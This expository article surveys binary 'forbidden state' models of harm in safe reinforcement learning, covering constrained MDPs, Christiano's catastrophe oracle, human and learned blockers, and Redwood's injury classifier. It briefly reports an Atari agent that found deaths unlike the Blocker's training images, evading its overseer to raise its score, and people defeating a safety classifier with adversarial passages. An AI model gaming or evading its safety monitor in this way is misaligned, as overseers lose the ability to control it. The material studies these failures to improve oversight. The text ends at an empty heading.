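# Binary catastrophic states in AI safety research: how they are used, what they miss and the alternatives

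## Harm as a set of forbidden states

In AI safety research, the binary catastrophic-state abstraction models harm by labelling some states of the world as forbidden and treating an agent as safe if and only if it never enters one. It is most common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A yes-or-no label is easy to check, and researchers can prove theorems about it. But the label doesn't distinguish between forbidden states, even though some may be far worse than others, and a state that isn't forbidden may still be one that nobody would want.

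### Decision processes

The Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts over time. Suppose a software agent looks after a server whose disk is nearly full. A state s describes the server at one moment, including which files are on the disk and which services are running. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, such as clearing a cache. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) is a number the designer assigns to each step, here the gigabytes freed.

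A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It may be random, in which case it gives a probability to each action in each state. An agent that follows its policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on of a single run. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the word "transition" for one step of it: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the usual formulation the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

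V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about memory. The probabilities for the next state depend on the current state and action only, and the path by which the agent arrived makes no difference. This is harmless as long as the description of the state includes everything relevant, which is not always so.

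### The forbidden set and its indicator

The model represents safety with a subset F of its states, called the forbidden set. The indicator function c(s) equals 1 if s is in F and 0 otherwise.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes two conditions that researchers build from this function. One caps the expected number of steps, possibly discounted, that the agent spends in F, and the other caps the probability that the agent enters F at all. Without discounting, the expected count can be much larger than the probability of entry but never smaller. For example, a policy that enters F in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for a hundred steps has an entry probability of 0.01 and an expected count of 1. A cap on the count is therefore the more cautious condition, and some researchers use it in place of the cap on probability,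 which is hard to handle directly. With a cap of zero, both conditions amount to "never enter F". Constrained Markov decision processes, which add costs and cost limits to the basic model, cover the general case.

An agent chooses states only indirectly, through its actions, so the label has to apply to actions. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), which presents a method for retraining a policy on a new task without losing its safety on the old one, uses a function U(s, a) that equals 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading directly into F, and 0 otherwise. In Frozen Lake, one of the paper's test environments, the forbidden states are holes in the ice. *SafeAdapt* calls the definition conservative, and it does give a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the same label as certainty. But the definition is also lenient, because U covers only the next step, so a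 move to a spot from which every further move ends in a hole gets a 0.

Everything outside F counts as equally acceptable. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) give a reason to accept this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer. That seems right for a robot arm that already keeps well clear of bystanders, but less so for lost data or hours of downtime, where less is nearly always better.

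### Four choices in one label

A researcher who adopts the abstraction usually makes four assumptions at once, none of which requires the others: harm takes only two values, it attaches to states and not to histories, somebody knows in advance what is harmful, and no amount of reward makes up for harm.

Wachi and colleagues define the cost of a step as any number between 0 and 1, so a forbidden set is the special case in which the cost is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. A method can also keep a forbidden set and grade the harm inside it. *FAITH* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning with a safety filter, uses a signed harm function h. A state is unsafe when h(s) is above zero, and the size of h measures how severe the violation is. This helps in states from which every policy leads to a violation, where the method minimises the peak harm along the trajectory. With a 0-or-1 indicator,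 the peak would be 1 whatever the agent did, so minimising it would not favour a minor violation over a severe one.

Labelling states as forbidden can fail to separate safe policies from unsafe ones. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a policy as safe if the agent, recalled at any moment, could still return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. The paper gives a counterexample to the idea that forbidding dangerous states and actions can guarantee this. Two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same intermediate state, B. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other goes on to repeat a different action and is certain to end in a sink, a state with no way out. No label on B is correct for both policies, because safety depends on what the agent does in B and how often it returns there. Moldovan and Abbeel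 conclude that safety is a property of policies, not states. Their example is strongest against simply removing some of the agent's options. It applies less to a cap on the probability of ever reaching the sink, which already constrains the whole policy even though its label applies to a single state.

History matters in a different way when harm accumulates. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes a robot that must cross a hazardous region, with a limit on its total time inside. Two routes that stay within the limit intersect, but a robot that switches routes at the intersection can exceed the limit, so it needs to know which way it came. The remedy is to add the remaining safety budget to the state. If the limit is 5 and the robot has spent 3 units of time in the hazard, the state now includes the number 2, and the rule "stay within 5 overall" becomes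 "never spend more than remains". Wachi and colleagues prove that the two rules are equivalent, with an adjustment for discounting. A modeller can therefore often account for history by enlarging the state, provided someone has noticed which part of the history matters.

Anisimov and colleagues assume that U is available, on the grounds that engineers can often specify forbidden pairs of states and actions even when they do not know how the system will respond. Other training methods rely on a catastrophe oracle, a judge that marks outcomes as catastrophic. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study an agent that must explore safely without knowing the safety constraint in advance. They make this possible by assuming regularity, which they express through a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts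 values at unvisited points from values at similar ones. The constraint is still strict, because in robotics a single unsafe action may wreck the system.

Refusing to trade harm against reward has a moral and a practical defence. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in a journal in 2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and Geibel and Wysotzki think it inappropriate to weigh an explosion against yield when human lives are at stake. Ray and colleagues make the practical argument that a designer who subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour cannot tell beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn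 nothing.

However, a designer can drop this choice and keep the other three. Suppose the agent on the server loses the equivalent of 20 gigabytes for each step in F. The labels are still binary and just as well known, but the agent will now enter F for a single step whenever that gains it 30 gigabytes. Only a cap of zero rules out this trade entirely. A higher cap has a similar but milder effect to the penalty, because the agent can still enter F for reward as long as it stays within the cap.

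### Where the definition came from

Later authors credit the definition to a 2008 conference paper by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, but that paper contains something rather different. In Ray and colleagues' summary of it, humans label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe one. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeat this in nearly the same words in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

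Hans and colleagues worked at Siemens and wanted a learning agent to explore the controls of an industrial plant without damaging it. They begin with transitions. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ, and an action is fatal if it has some chance of producing such a transition. Three kinds of state follow:

- A state is supercritical if no policy, starting from there, can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs.
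- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

In this scheme, an engineer sets one number, τ, and no human labels any state. The categories follow from how the plant behaves, which the agent has to discover. According to the paper, one can hardly specify a safety function in advance in practice, and the agent estimates it from the data it has already collected. The paper therefore makes only some of the four choices. "Fatal" is a yes-or-no label, and later reward does not compensate for it, but the label applies to transitions rather than to states, and nobody knows the labels beforehand.

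The test case, a simplified gas turbine, also shows why the supercritical category was needed. The turbine has a fuel level f between 0 and 1 and a level of humming h that can damage it. At each step the agent can lower the fuel by 0.05, raise it by the same amount or leave it alone, and the humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level (subject to a small minimum). The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and the threshold τ is −1. Arriving at a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming level of 5 earns a reward of about 2.7, more than double the optimal policy's average. Yet even if the agent then reduces the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 9 and then 15.3, and the reward drops to 0.1 and then −6.3. Holding or raising the fuel is no better. A label based on current reward would therefore rate this state as excellent even though damage is already unavoidable.

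Geibel and Wysotzki come closer to the definition later authors have in mind. They define a set of "error states", end the run when the agent enters one, and assign a penalty of 1 if the run ends that way and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is exactly the probability of ending in an error state. Their paper extends a method that Geibel published in 2001. Hans and colleagues, who set out to make exploration safe, cite that earlier work among approaches that either assume knowledge of the system or tolerate undesirable states during exploration.

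### The server that needs disk space

The server example illustrates how a forbidden set affects a decision. The agent has six possible actions and maximises the gigabytes it frees. The figures are invented, and the losses measure damage to the company and its customers in arbitrary units. Waiting also has a loss, because a full disk causes problems.

| Action | Space freed | Loss | Can someone undo it? | On the forbidden list? |
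|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 GB | 10 | Yes | No |
| Clear caches | 5 GB | 2 | Yes | No |
| Delete old logs | 60 GB | 60 with probability 0.1 (if a later audit needs them), otherwise 0 | No | No |
| Move a production table | 30 GB | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the payment service for an hour | 50 GB | 40 | Yes | No |
| Slow down users | 40 GB | 8 | Yes | No |

The forbidden set F contains the states in which the production table is no longer in its place, so U equals 1 for moving the table and 0 for every other action. The five remaining actions are equally acceptable under this label, and the agent deletes the logs because that frees the most space.

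Deleting the logs is the only action in the table that nobody can undo, and it has the largest possible loss. The list excluded the action with the smallest loss, but this did not change the outcome, because an agent with no list would also have deleted the logs. Adding log deletion to the list does not solve the problem, because the agent then stops the payment service, at a loss of 40.

A better list would avoid this failure. If it included both log deletion and the payment outage, the agent would slow down users instead, at a tolerable loss of 8. But whoever writes that list must first weigh how large each loss is, how likely it is and whether it is permanent, and the label records none of this for use in the next case. Forbidding the bad outcome itself is not enough either. Suppose F includes the state in which an audit finds the logs missing, but not the deletion itself. The audit comes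 later, so a label that covers only the next step still gives the deletion a 0. The state right after the deletion would be supercritical by the reasoning of Hans and colleagues, since nothing the agent does from then on can rule out the audit.

Other measures of harm lead to different choices among the same six actions. For example, the expected loss from deleting the logs is 0.1 × 60 = 6. An agent that only minimized expected loss would move the production table, which is the one thing the list forbids.

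## Training agents against a catastrophe label

The list in the server example failed because its author had to choose the forbidden states in advance. A designer can keep the yes-or-no label without writing such a list if someone can judge whether an agent's actions were catastrophic. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model of training built around such a judge, which he called an oracle.

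### Christiano's model

Christiano counts an event as a catastrophe if we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The agent works in episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the designer can show any transcript to an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, and ask whether it is catastrophic. The transcript can be imaginary, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is acting in the world, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

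The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we could fairly expect an agent to cope with them. The label is therefore binary but depends on context. Suppose the agent on the server deletes the old logs. The oracle can let the deletion pass if an earlier message in the transcript confirms that the auditors have their own copy. Without that message, it can label the same deletion catastrophic, even though the disk ends up in the same state. The oracle might also excuse the agent if every clock and record on the server had been wrong in the same way, so that last week's logs looked ten years old.

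Christiano keeps two of the four choices that usually come with a forbidden set, the two-valued label and the refusal to trade catastrophe for reward. He drops the idea that harm attaches to states and the need to list the harms beforehand. Somebody still has to recognise the harms, and a person can do this for a weak system. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano thinks the judge would then have to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

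He measures performance with two numbers: the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the total reward if no such failure occurs. The agent should do about as well as the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. With unlimited access to the oracle, there is a simple way to get there, which Christiano calls hardening. Before each real episode, the designer does the following:

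1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is, let the agent begin the real episode.

The loop ends because a competent learner can make only a limited number of catastrophic mistakes before it learns to avoid them. But step 1 can involve too many sequences to try. If an episode contains 20 observations and each can take 10 values, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and each further observation multiplies that number by ten.

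Christiano therefore suggests replacing the search with a game. A second learner, the adversary, plays the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Both players train on each win, and the real episode starts only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. Christiano hoped that if a skilled adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, none will occur in the real episode either. He did not think this would work on its own. If the adversary misses a kind of failure, the training doesn't protect against it.

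### The case for "never"

For some harms, good average performance is the wrong goal. A surgical robot that kills a patient, for example, cannot make up for it by performing other operations well. But in online learning, where an agent learns while it acts, researchers usually count an algorithm as successful if its average shortfall per step goes to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this standard allows any number of serious mistakes, as long as there are enough good steps to bring the average down.

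A yes-or-no label is also easier for people to supply. An engineer may be sure that losing a customer's records is unacceptable without knowing how many gigabytes of free space would justify the loss.

The label can also guide a search for rare failures, which ordinary training gives a learner little chance to correct. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, estimates how much a targeted search can help. In its setup, a learner has to pick one of several policies after a trial phase in which catastrophes do no damage. If the learner draws its trial cases at random, the number it needs grows as the tolerated risk shrinks, and the post considers a very small tolerated risk. If it draws them using a rough guess about where catastrophes lie, the number depends instead on how good the guess is. According to the post, a good enough guess may be very hard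 to find. A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, lets an opponent choose the cases and makes the learner decide when to use its harmless trials. Even then, the learner needs such trials on only a shrinking fraction of steps.

I none of these arguments is "never" literally achievable.

Any car that drives has some chance of killing someone, and Christiano's own measure is a probability of catastrophe. Somebody has to decide how low that probability must be, which is hard without some idea of how bad the catastrophe is and what would have to be given up to avoid it.

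Christiano also assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the world does. In the comments on his proposal, a reader objected that this fails if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes. For any outcome the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does, so no policy is safe. Christiano's two conditions avoid this problem, since an agent that decided well has not caused a catastrophe in his sense. But as the same reader pointed out, the training then targets only catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen. Another concern raised in the discussion was that an agent held responsible for every disaster might neglect its task and spend its resources on preventing disasters. The oracle must therefore decide how much foresight to demand, and the proposal includes no method for doing so.

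### A human who blocks actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one that a human overseer would not accept in any circumstances, including the first minutes of training. The overseer watches the agent play a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the overseer substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the overseer's decisions, takes over from the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

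Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight by a human and then by the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

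For comparison, the researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agents could gain, but they kept causing catastrophes at a low rate because they forgot to avoid them. Even after mastering the game, an agent that was still learning attempted about 12 catastrophes per thousand episodes, while one with learning and randomness both switched off attempted none. When the label affects only the reward, an agent that forgets has to relearn what to avoid, but a Blocker can still stop it in the meantime.

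The Road Runner result depended heavily on how the frames were labelled. An early Blocker worked well for most of 16 million frames, but then deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment, and it had found a way of dying that looked unlike the Blocker's training images. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

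They had also chosen catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game and only had to recognize when a catastrophe was about to happen. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiment did not test such cases, which resemble the supercritical states of Hans and colleagues, where damage is already unavoidable.

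Human time was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But an agent that has already learned to be careful rarely attempts a catastrophe. With ρ at 100,000, the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. The better the agent behaves, the more a label for its remaining failures costs.

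Later work has tried to automate more of the overseer's job. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), which concerns robots that learn in the physical world, earlier systems of this kind generally relied on a person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method trains a second agent to choose when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, though a human can still take over as a last resort.

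### Injuries in stories

Christiano also suggested the project behind *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. Continuations in which a character was injured stood in for catastrophes. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each continuation was to contain an injury and rejected those above a set threshold.

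The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which people looked for passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, and the team added these passages to the training data. Contractors wrote the examples by hand in the first round, a language model paraphrased them in the second, and contractors had software to help them in the third.

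With the software, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier, up from 13 for the original. Without it, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. There was no measurable gain on ordinary passages. Every version of the classifier, including the one with no adversarial training, missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of about 100,000. The miss rate was this low in large part because the threshold was very strict. The classifier rejected anything with a score above roughly 0.2%, which included about a quarter of the harmless passages. Readers still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, but that many false alarms might be unacceptable in a task where they do more harm.

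Even this simple catastrophe needed a careful definition. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The harm had to be new, or worse than the excerpt had suggested, and it had to have begun by the end of the continuation. Under these rules, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones, so the search had moved towards cases that people were unsure how to label.

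The binary label contributed to this. Contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping the passage injurious, and a hint of an old wound met that requirement as well as an explicit death. Daniel Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a follow-up later that year, that most of the contractors' examples were borderline and that the classifier still failed on blatant ones. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to produce a graphic death that the classifier passed. Ziegler thought it would have helped to reward contractors for the worst failures they could find, which would in effect grade the harm during the search even if the final label stayed binary.

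Ziegler also regretted the optimistic tone of the team's first announcement, and thought they had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make that mistake less often. The catastrophes that worry the team most require skill, so a system that causes one should also be able to recognise and avoid it. The team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program can check for failures.

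### Asking for help

Both experiments relied on examples of catastrophe, or of attempts at it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that learns without them. At each step t the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then the product

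μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The catastrophe is still all or nothing, and only its probability varies. Multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step penalizes small risks much more than averaging those chances does. An agent with a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 steps.

The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

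They first prove that this is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that help in one section gives the agent no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks add up. With a million steps and 10,000 sections, a wrong guess might carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If half the steps are wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, whereas the mentor always avoids it.

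The positive result also assumes local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. It further assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophe were impossible. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which limits how often it departs from what the mentor would do. When the input is far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering, it asks for help, which limits the damage from any one mistake. Under these assumptions, the regret and the rate of asking go to zero.

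The bounds on the agent's regret and on its number of requests depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound shrinks with the number of steps T as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and one dimension, the bounds are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for requests. With ten dimensions, they are about 0.5 and 720,000. An agent may do better than these upper limits, but they offer little reassurance when its situation takes hundreds of numbers to describe.

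The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. Local generalization can also fail at a sharp boundary. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity. The paper's answer is that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to detect unfamiliar cases, not construct the description itself. That is easier, but it still requires a detector that can detect the boundary.

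The earlier paper left open whether such an agent can earn high reward as well as stay safe. In the 2026 paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues consider environments in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their general model also approaches the mentor's average reward in these environments. This does not imply that avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment is enough for high reward there. They also show that the method works if the agent minimises a sum, which they interpret as the total irreversible damage, instead of a product. The proof therefore does not depend on treating catastrophe as a single all-or-nothing event.

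*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes both the mentor and the binary label. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can be arbitrarily bad. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that it is harmful. But if every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee good results.

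All of this relies on abstaining being safe. On the server, waiting does five times as much damage as clearing the caches.

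## Indicator costs in constrained reinforcement learning

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a cost function instead of an oracle or a mentor. The designer writes this function, which assigns a number to each step, and sets a limit on how much cost a policy may incur. In the best-known benchmarks, that number is an indicator cost, which is 1 for a step with an unsafe event and 0 for every other step. The theory allows costs of any size, but the binary version became standard through the software that researchers use to compare their algorithms.

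### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d to the basic model. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected reward V(π) among those that satisfy

C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

The usual way to enforce the limit is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. Training then looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

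V(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

If the policy costs too much, a larger λ makes this expression smaller, so the minimisation drives the price up. If the policy is within its limit, the price falls, though never below zero. In practice, training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy for the combined reward r − λc, holding λ fixed.
2. Add η (C(π) − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and replace a negative result with zero.

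Step 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the expected total of r − λc is V(π) − λC(π) when reward and cost have the same discount factor. Wachi and colleagues think this is one reason the formulation is popular.

Suppose the server's disk fills up every night for 100 nights, and the agent must free space each time. The designer's improved list assigns a cost of 1 to deleting logs, stopping the payment service and moving the production table, and a cost of 0 to everything else. The cost limit is 25, and there is no discounting. The best action with cost 0 is slowing down users, which frees 40 GB, and the best with cost 1 is deleting logs, which frees 60 GB.

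At a price of zero, the agent deletes logs every night, for a total cost of 100 per round of 100 nights. With η = 0.12, the price rises by 0.12 × 75 = 9 GB after each round, from 0 to 9 to 18 to 27. At 27, a deletion is worth only 60 − 27 = 33 GB, so the agent slows down users every night instead and the cost drops to zero. The price then falls by 3 GB per round, to 24, 21 and 18. At 18, a deletion is worth 42 GB, so the agent deletes logs again, and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost over the four rounds of a cycle is 25, but the cost is 100 in one round and zero in the other three.

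The best policy within the limit deletes logs on a random quarter of the nights and frees 4,500 GB on average. It corresponds to a multiplier of 20 GB, at which the agent has no preference between the two actions. A real learner also swings, but more mildly than in this example, because it changes its policy gradually. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 algorithms on simulated robots and found that a standard Lagrangian method swung between very unsafe and very cautious behaviour more than a method without a multiplier. It swung less when the multiplier also responded to past errors and to how fast the cost was changing.

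With an indicator cost, the agent in the example uses its 25 allowed unsafe nights for whichever forbidden action frees the most space. If stopping the payment service freed 61 GB instead of 50, the agent would cause an outage on all 25 nights, although an outage does 40 units of damage and a deletion only 6 on average.

### Seven kinds of constraint

Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of constraint, one of which is a cap on expected total cost. In their survey, they list representative work on each kind, 46 entries in all, and note which algorithms are available in shared software libraries. The counts below come from that list.

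| What the policy must keep within a limit | Entries | In a shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 22 | 13 |
| Expected number of steps in forbidden states | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of ever entering a forbidden state | 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost, with probability 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost at each step, with probability 1 and a fixed limit | 8 | 0 |
| Cost at each step, with probability 1 and a limit that can change | 2 | 0 |

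The forbidden-state constraint caps expected total cost, where the cost is the indicator of F. Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to show that a cap on expected total cost is a special case of a cap on expected cost at each step, where the limit changes from step to step.

Very different behaviours can have the same expected total. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the expected number spent in a danger zone must not exceed 25. A robot that spends 25 steps of every run there satisfies the constraint. So does a robot that spends all 1,000 steps there in one run out of forty and never enters the zone in the others. The difference may not matter much if the danger zone is a wet floor, but if it is a motorway, the designer probably wanted to limit something else, such as the probability of ever entering it.

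That probability doesn't break down into a sum over steps, which is why researchers often cap the expected count instead. The substitution rests on the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If pₜ is the chance of being in F at step t, then

P(the agent ever enters F) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

and the right-hand side is the expected number of steps in F. With a risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1.0, which is no information at all. If the steps are independent, the true probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If they aren't, it could be as low as 0.001 (one run in a thousand spends every step in F) or as high as 1 (every run enters F exactly once).

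The bound is much tighter when the risk is small. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of entry can cap the expected count at 0.01, which allows an average risk of 0.00001 per step over 1,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the true probability is then 0.00995, very close to the cap. The bound is still stricter than necessary when an agent that enters F tends to stay there, because every step in F adds to the count.

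A constraint that must hold at every step with probability 1 is stricter. With an indicator cost, any fixed limit below 1 rules out F entirely, while a graded cost can take any value up to the limit. For example, a car may drive at any speed up to the speed limit, which may change along the road. Wachi and colleagues observe that such constraints usually produce safer policies with lower rewards.

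Nearly half of the entries, and 13 of the 15 that are in a shared library, use expected total cost. The survey doesn't cover every algorithm, but it recommends a library as the easiest way to start, and someone who follows that advice will mostly find algorithms that limit average cost. Of the 17 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under this constraint, only one is guaranteed to be safe during training, compared with seven of the eight that have a fixed limit at every step. A designer who needs a catastrophe never to happen therefore needs a limit at every step, for which there is less ready-made software.

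### The case for constraints over penalties

Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard way to specify safety. The main alternative is a fixed penalty whose size the designer has to guess. With a constraint, the designer chooses the outcome, and training finds the penalty needed to achieve it.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) illustrates the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

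Constraints and penalties are closely related. In the server example, a designer who knew the right penalty could have set it at 20 GB per deletion, and the best constrained policy would have been among the best policies under that penalty. With a constraint, the designer instead has to decide how many collisions are tolerable, which seems easier than deciding how much reward to subtract for each one. But the tolerable number depends on the kind of collision. A city might tolerate a hundred scraped bumpers a year but no pedestrian deaths, so a single limit for both makes little sense.

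The constraint doesn't remove the need for tuning either. Someone has to choose the initial value of λ and how fast it changes, and Ji and colleagues found Lagrangian methods sensitive to both. If λ starts too high, the agent explores cautiously and may not learn the task, while an initial value that is too low delays safe behaviour. Training becomes unstable if λ changes too quickly and takes longer if it changes too slowly.

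Ray and colleagues also object that a penalty does nothing to ensure safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. That is correct, but it also applies to a Lagrange multiplier, which rises only after the agent has incurred too much cost. They acknowledge that standard learners of this type, which neither store past experience nor build a model of the world, have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Constraints allow for methods that are safer during training, but most of the methods in common use are not.

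Another argument for separating "do" from "don't" is that the "don't" can stay the same when the task changes. A robot retrained to assemble a different product needs a new reward, but the rule against hitting people still applies. Ray and colleagues therefore conjecture that a learned cost function will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. This is plausible for a rule that general, but less so for "don't delete logs", because whether that rule should apply depends on what the logs are for.

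Critics reply that a cost function can also be wrong, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs. This helps with harm that people can't define, but only if they recognise it when they see it. Christiano's oracle had the same limitation.

Finally, in a constrained problem, the limit d is a natural choice for the saturation point, beyond which less harm brings no useful gain in safety. Ray and colleagues accordingly rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, whatever their rewards. With a limit of 25, a robot that does its task very well but takes 26 unsafe steps per run ranks below a useless one that takes 24. But they don't apply the idea consistently. If two agents keep the limit and earn equal rewards, they prefer the one that incurred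 less cost during training, which suggests that they still saw value in reducing harm.

These arguments support graded costs as well as binary ones. A limit on total minutes of downtime, or on the total force of all collisions, also lets the designer choose an outcome, separates safety from reward and has a saturation point. If anything, saturation favors graded costs, because a total can stop mattering at a certain amount of harm only if it measures the amount of harm. To explain the choice of 0 and 1, one has to look at the benchmarks.

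### How Safety Gym made the cost binary

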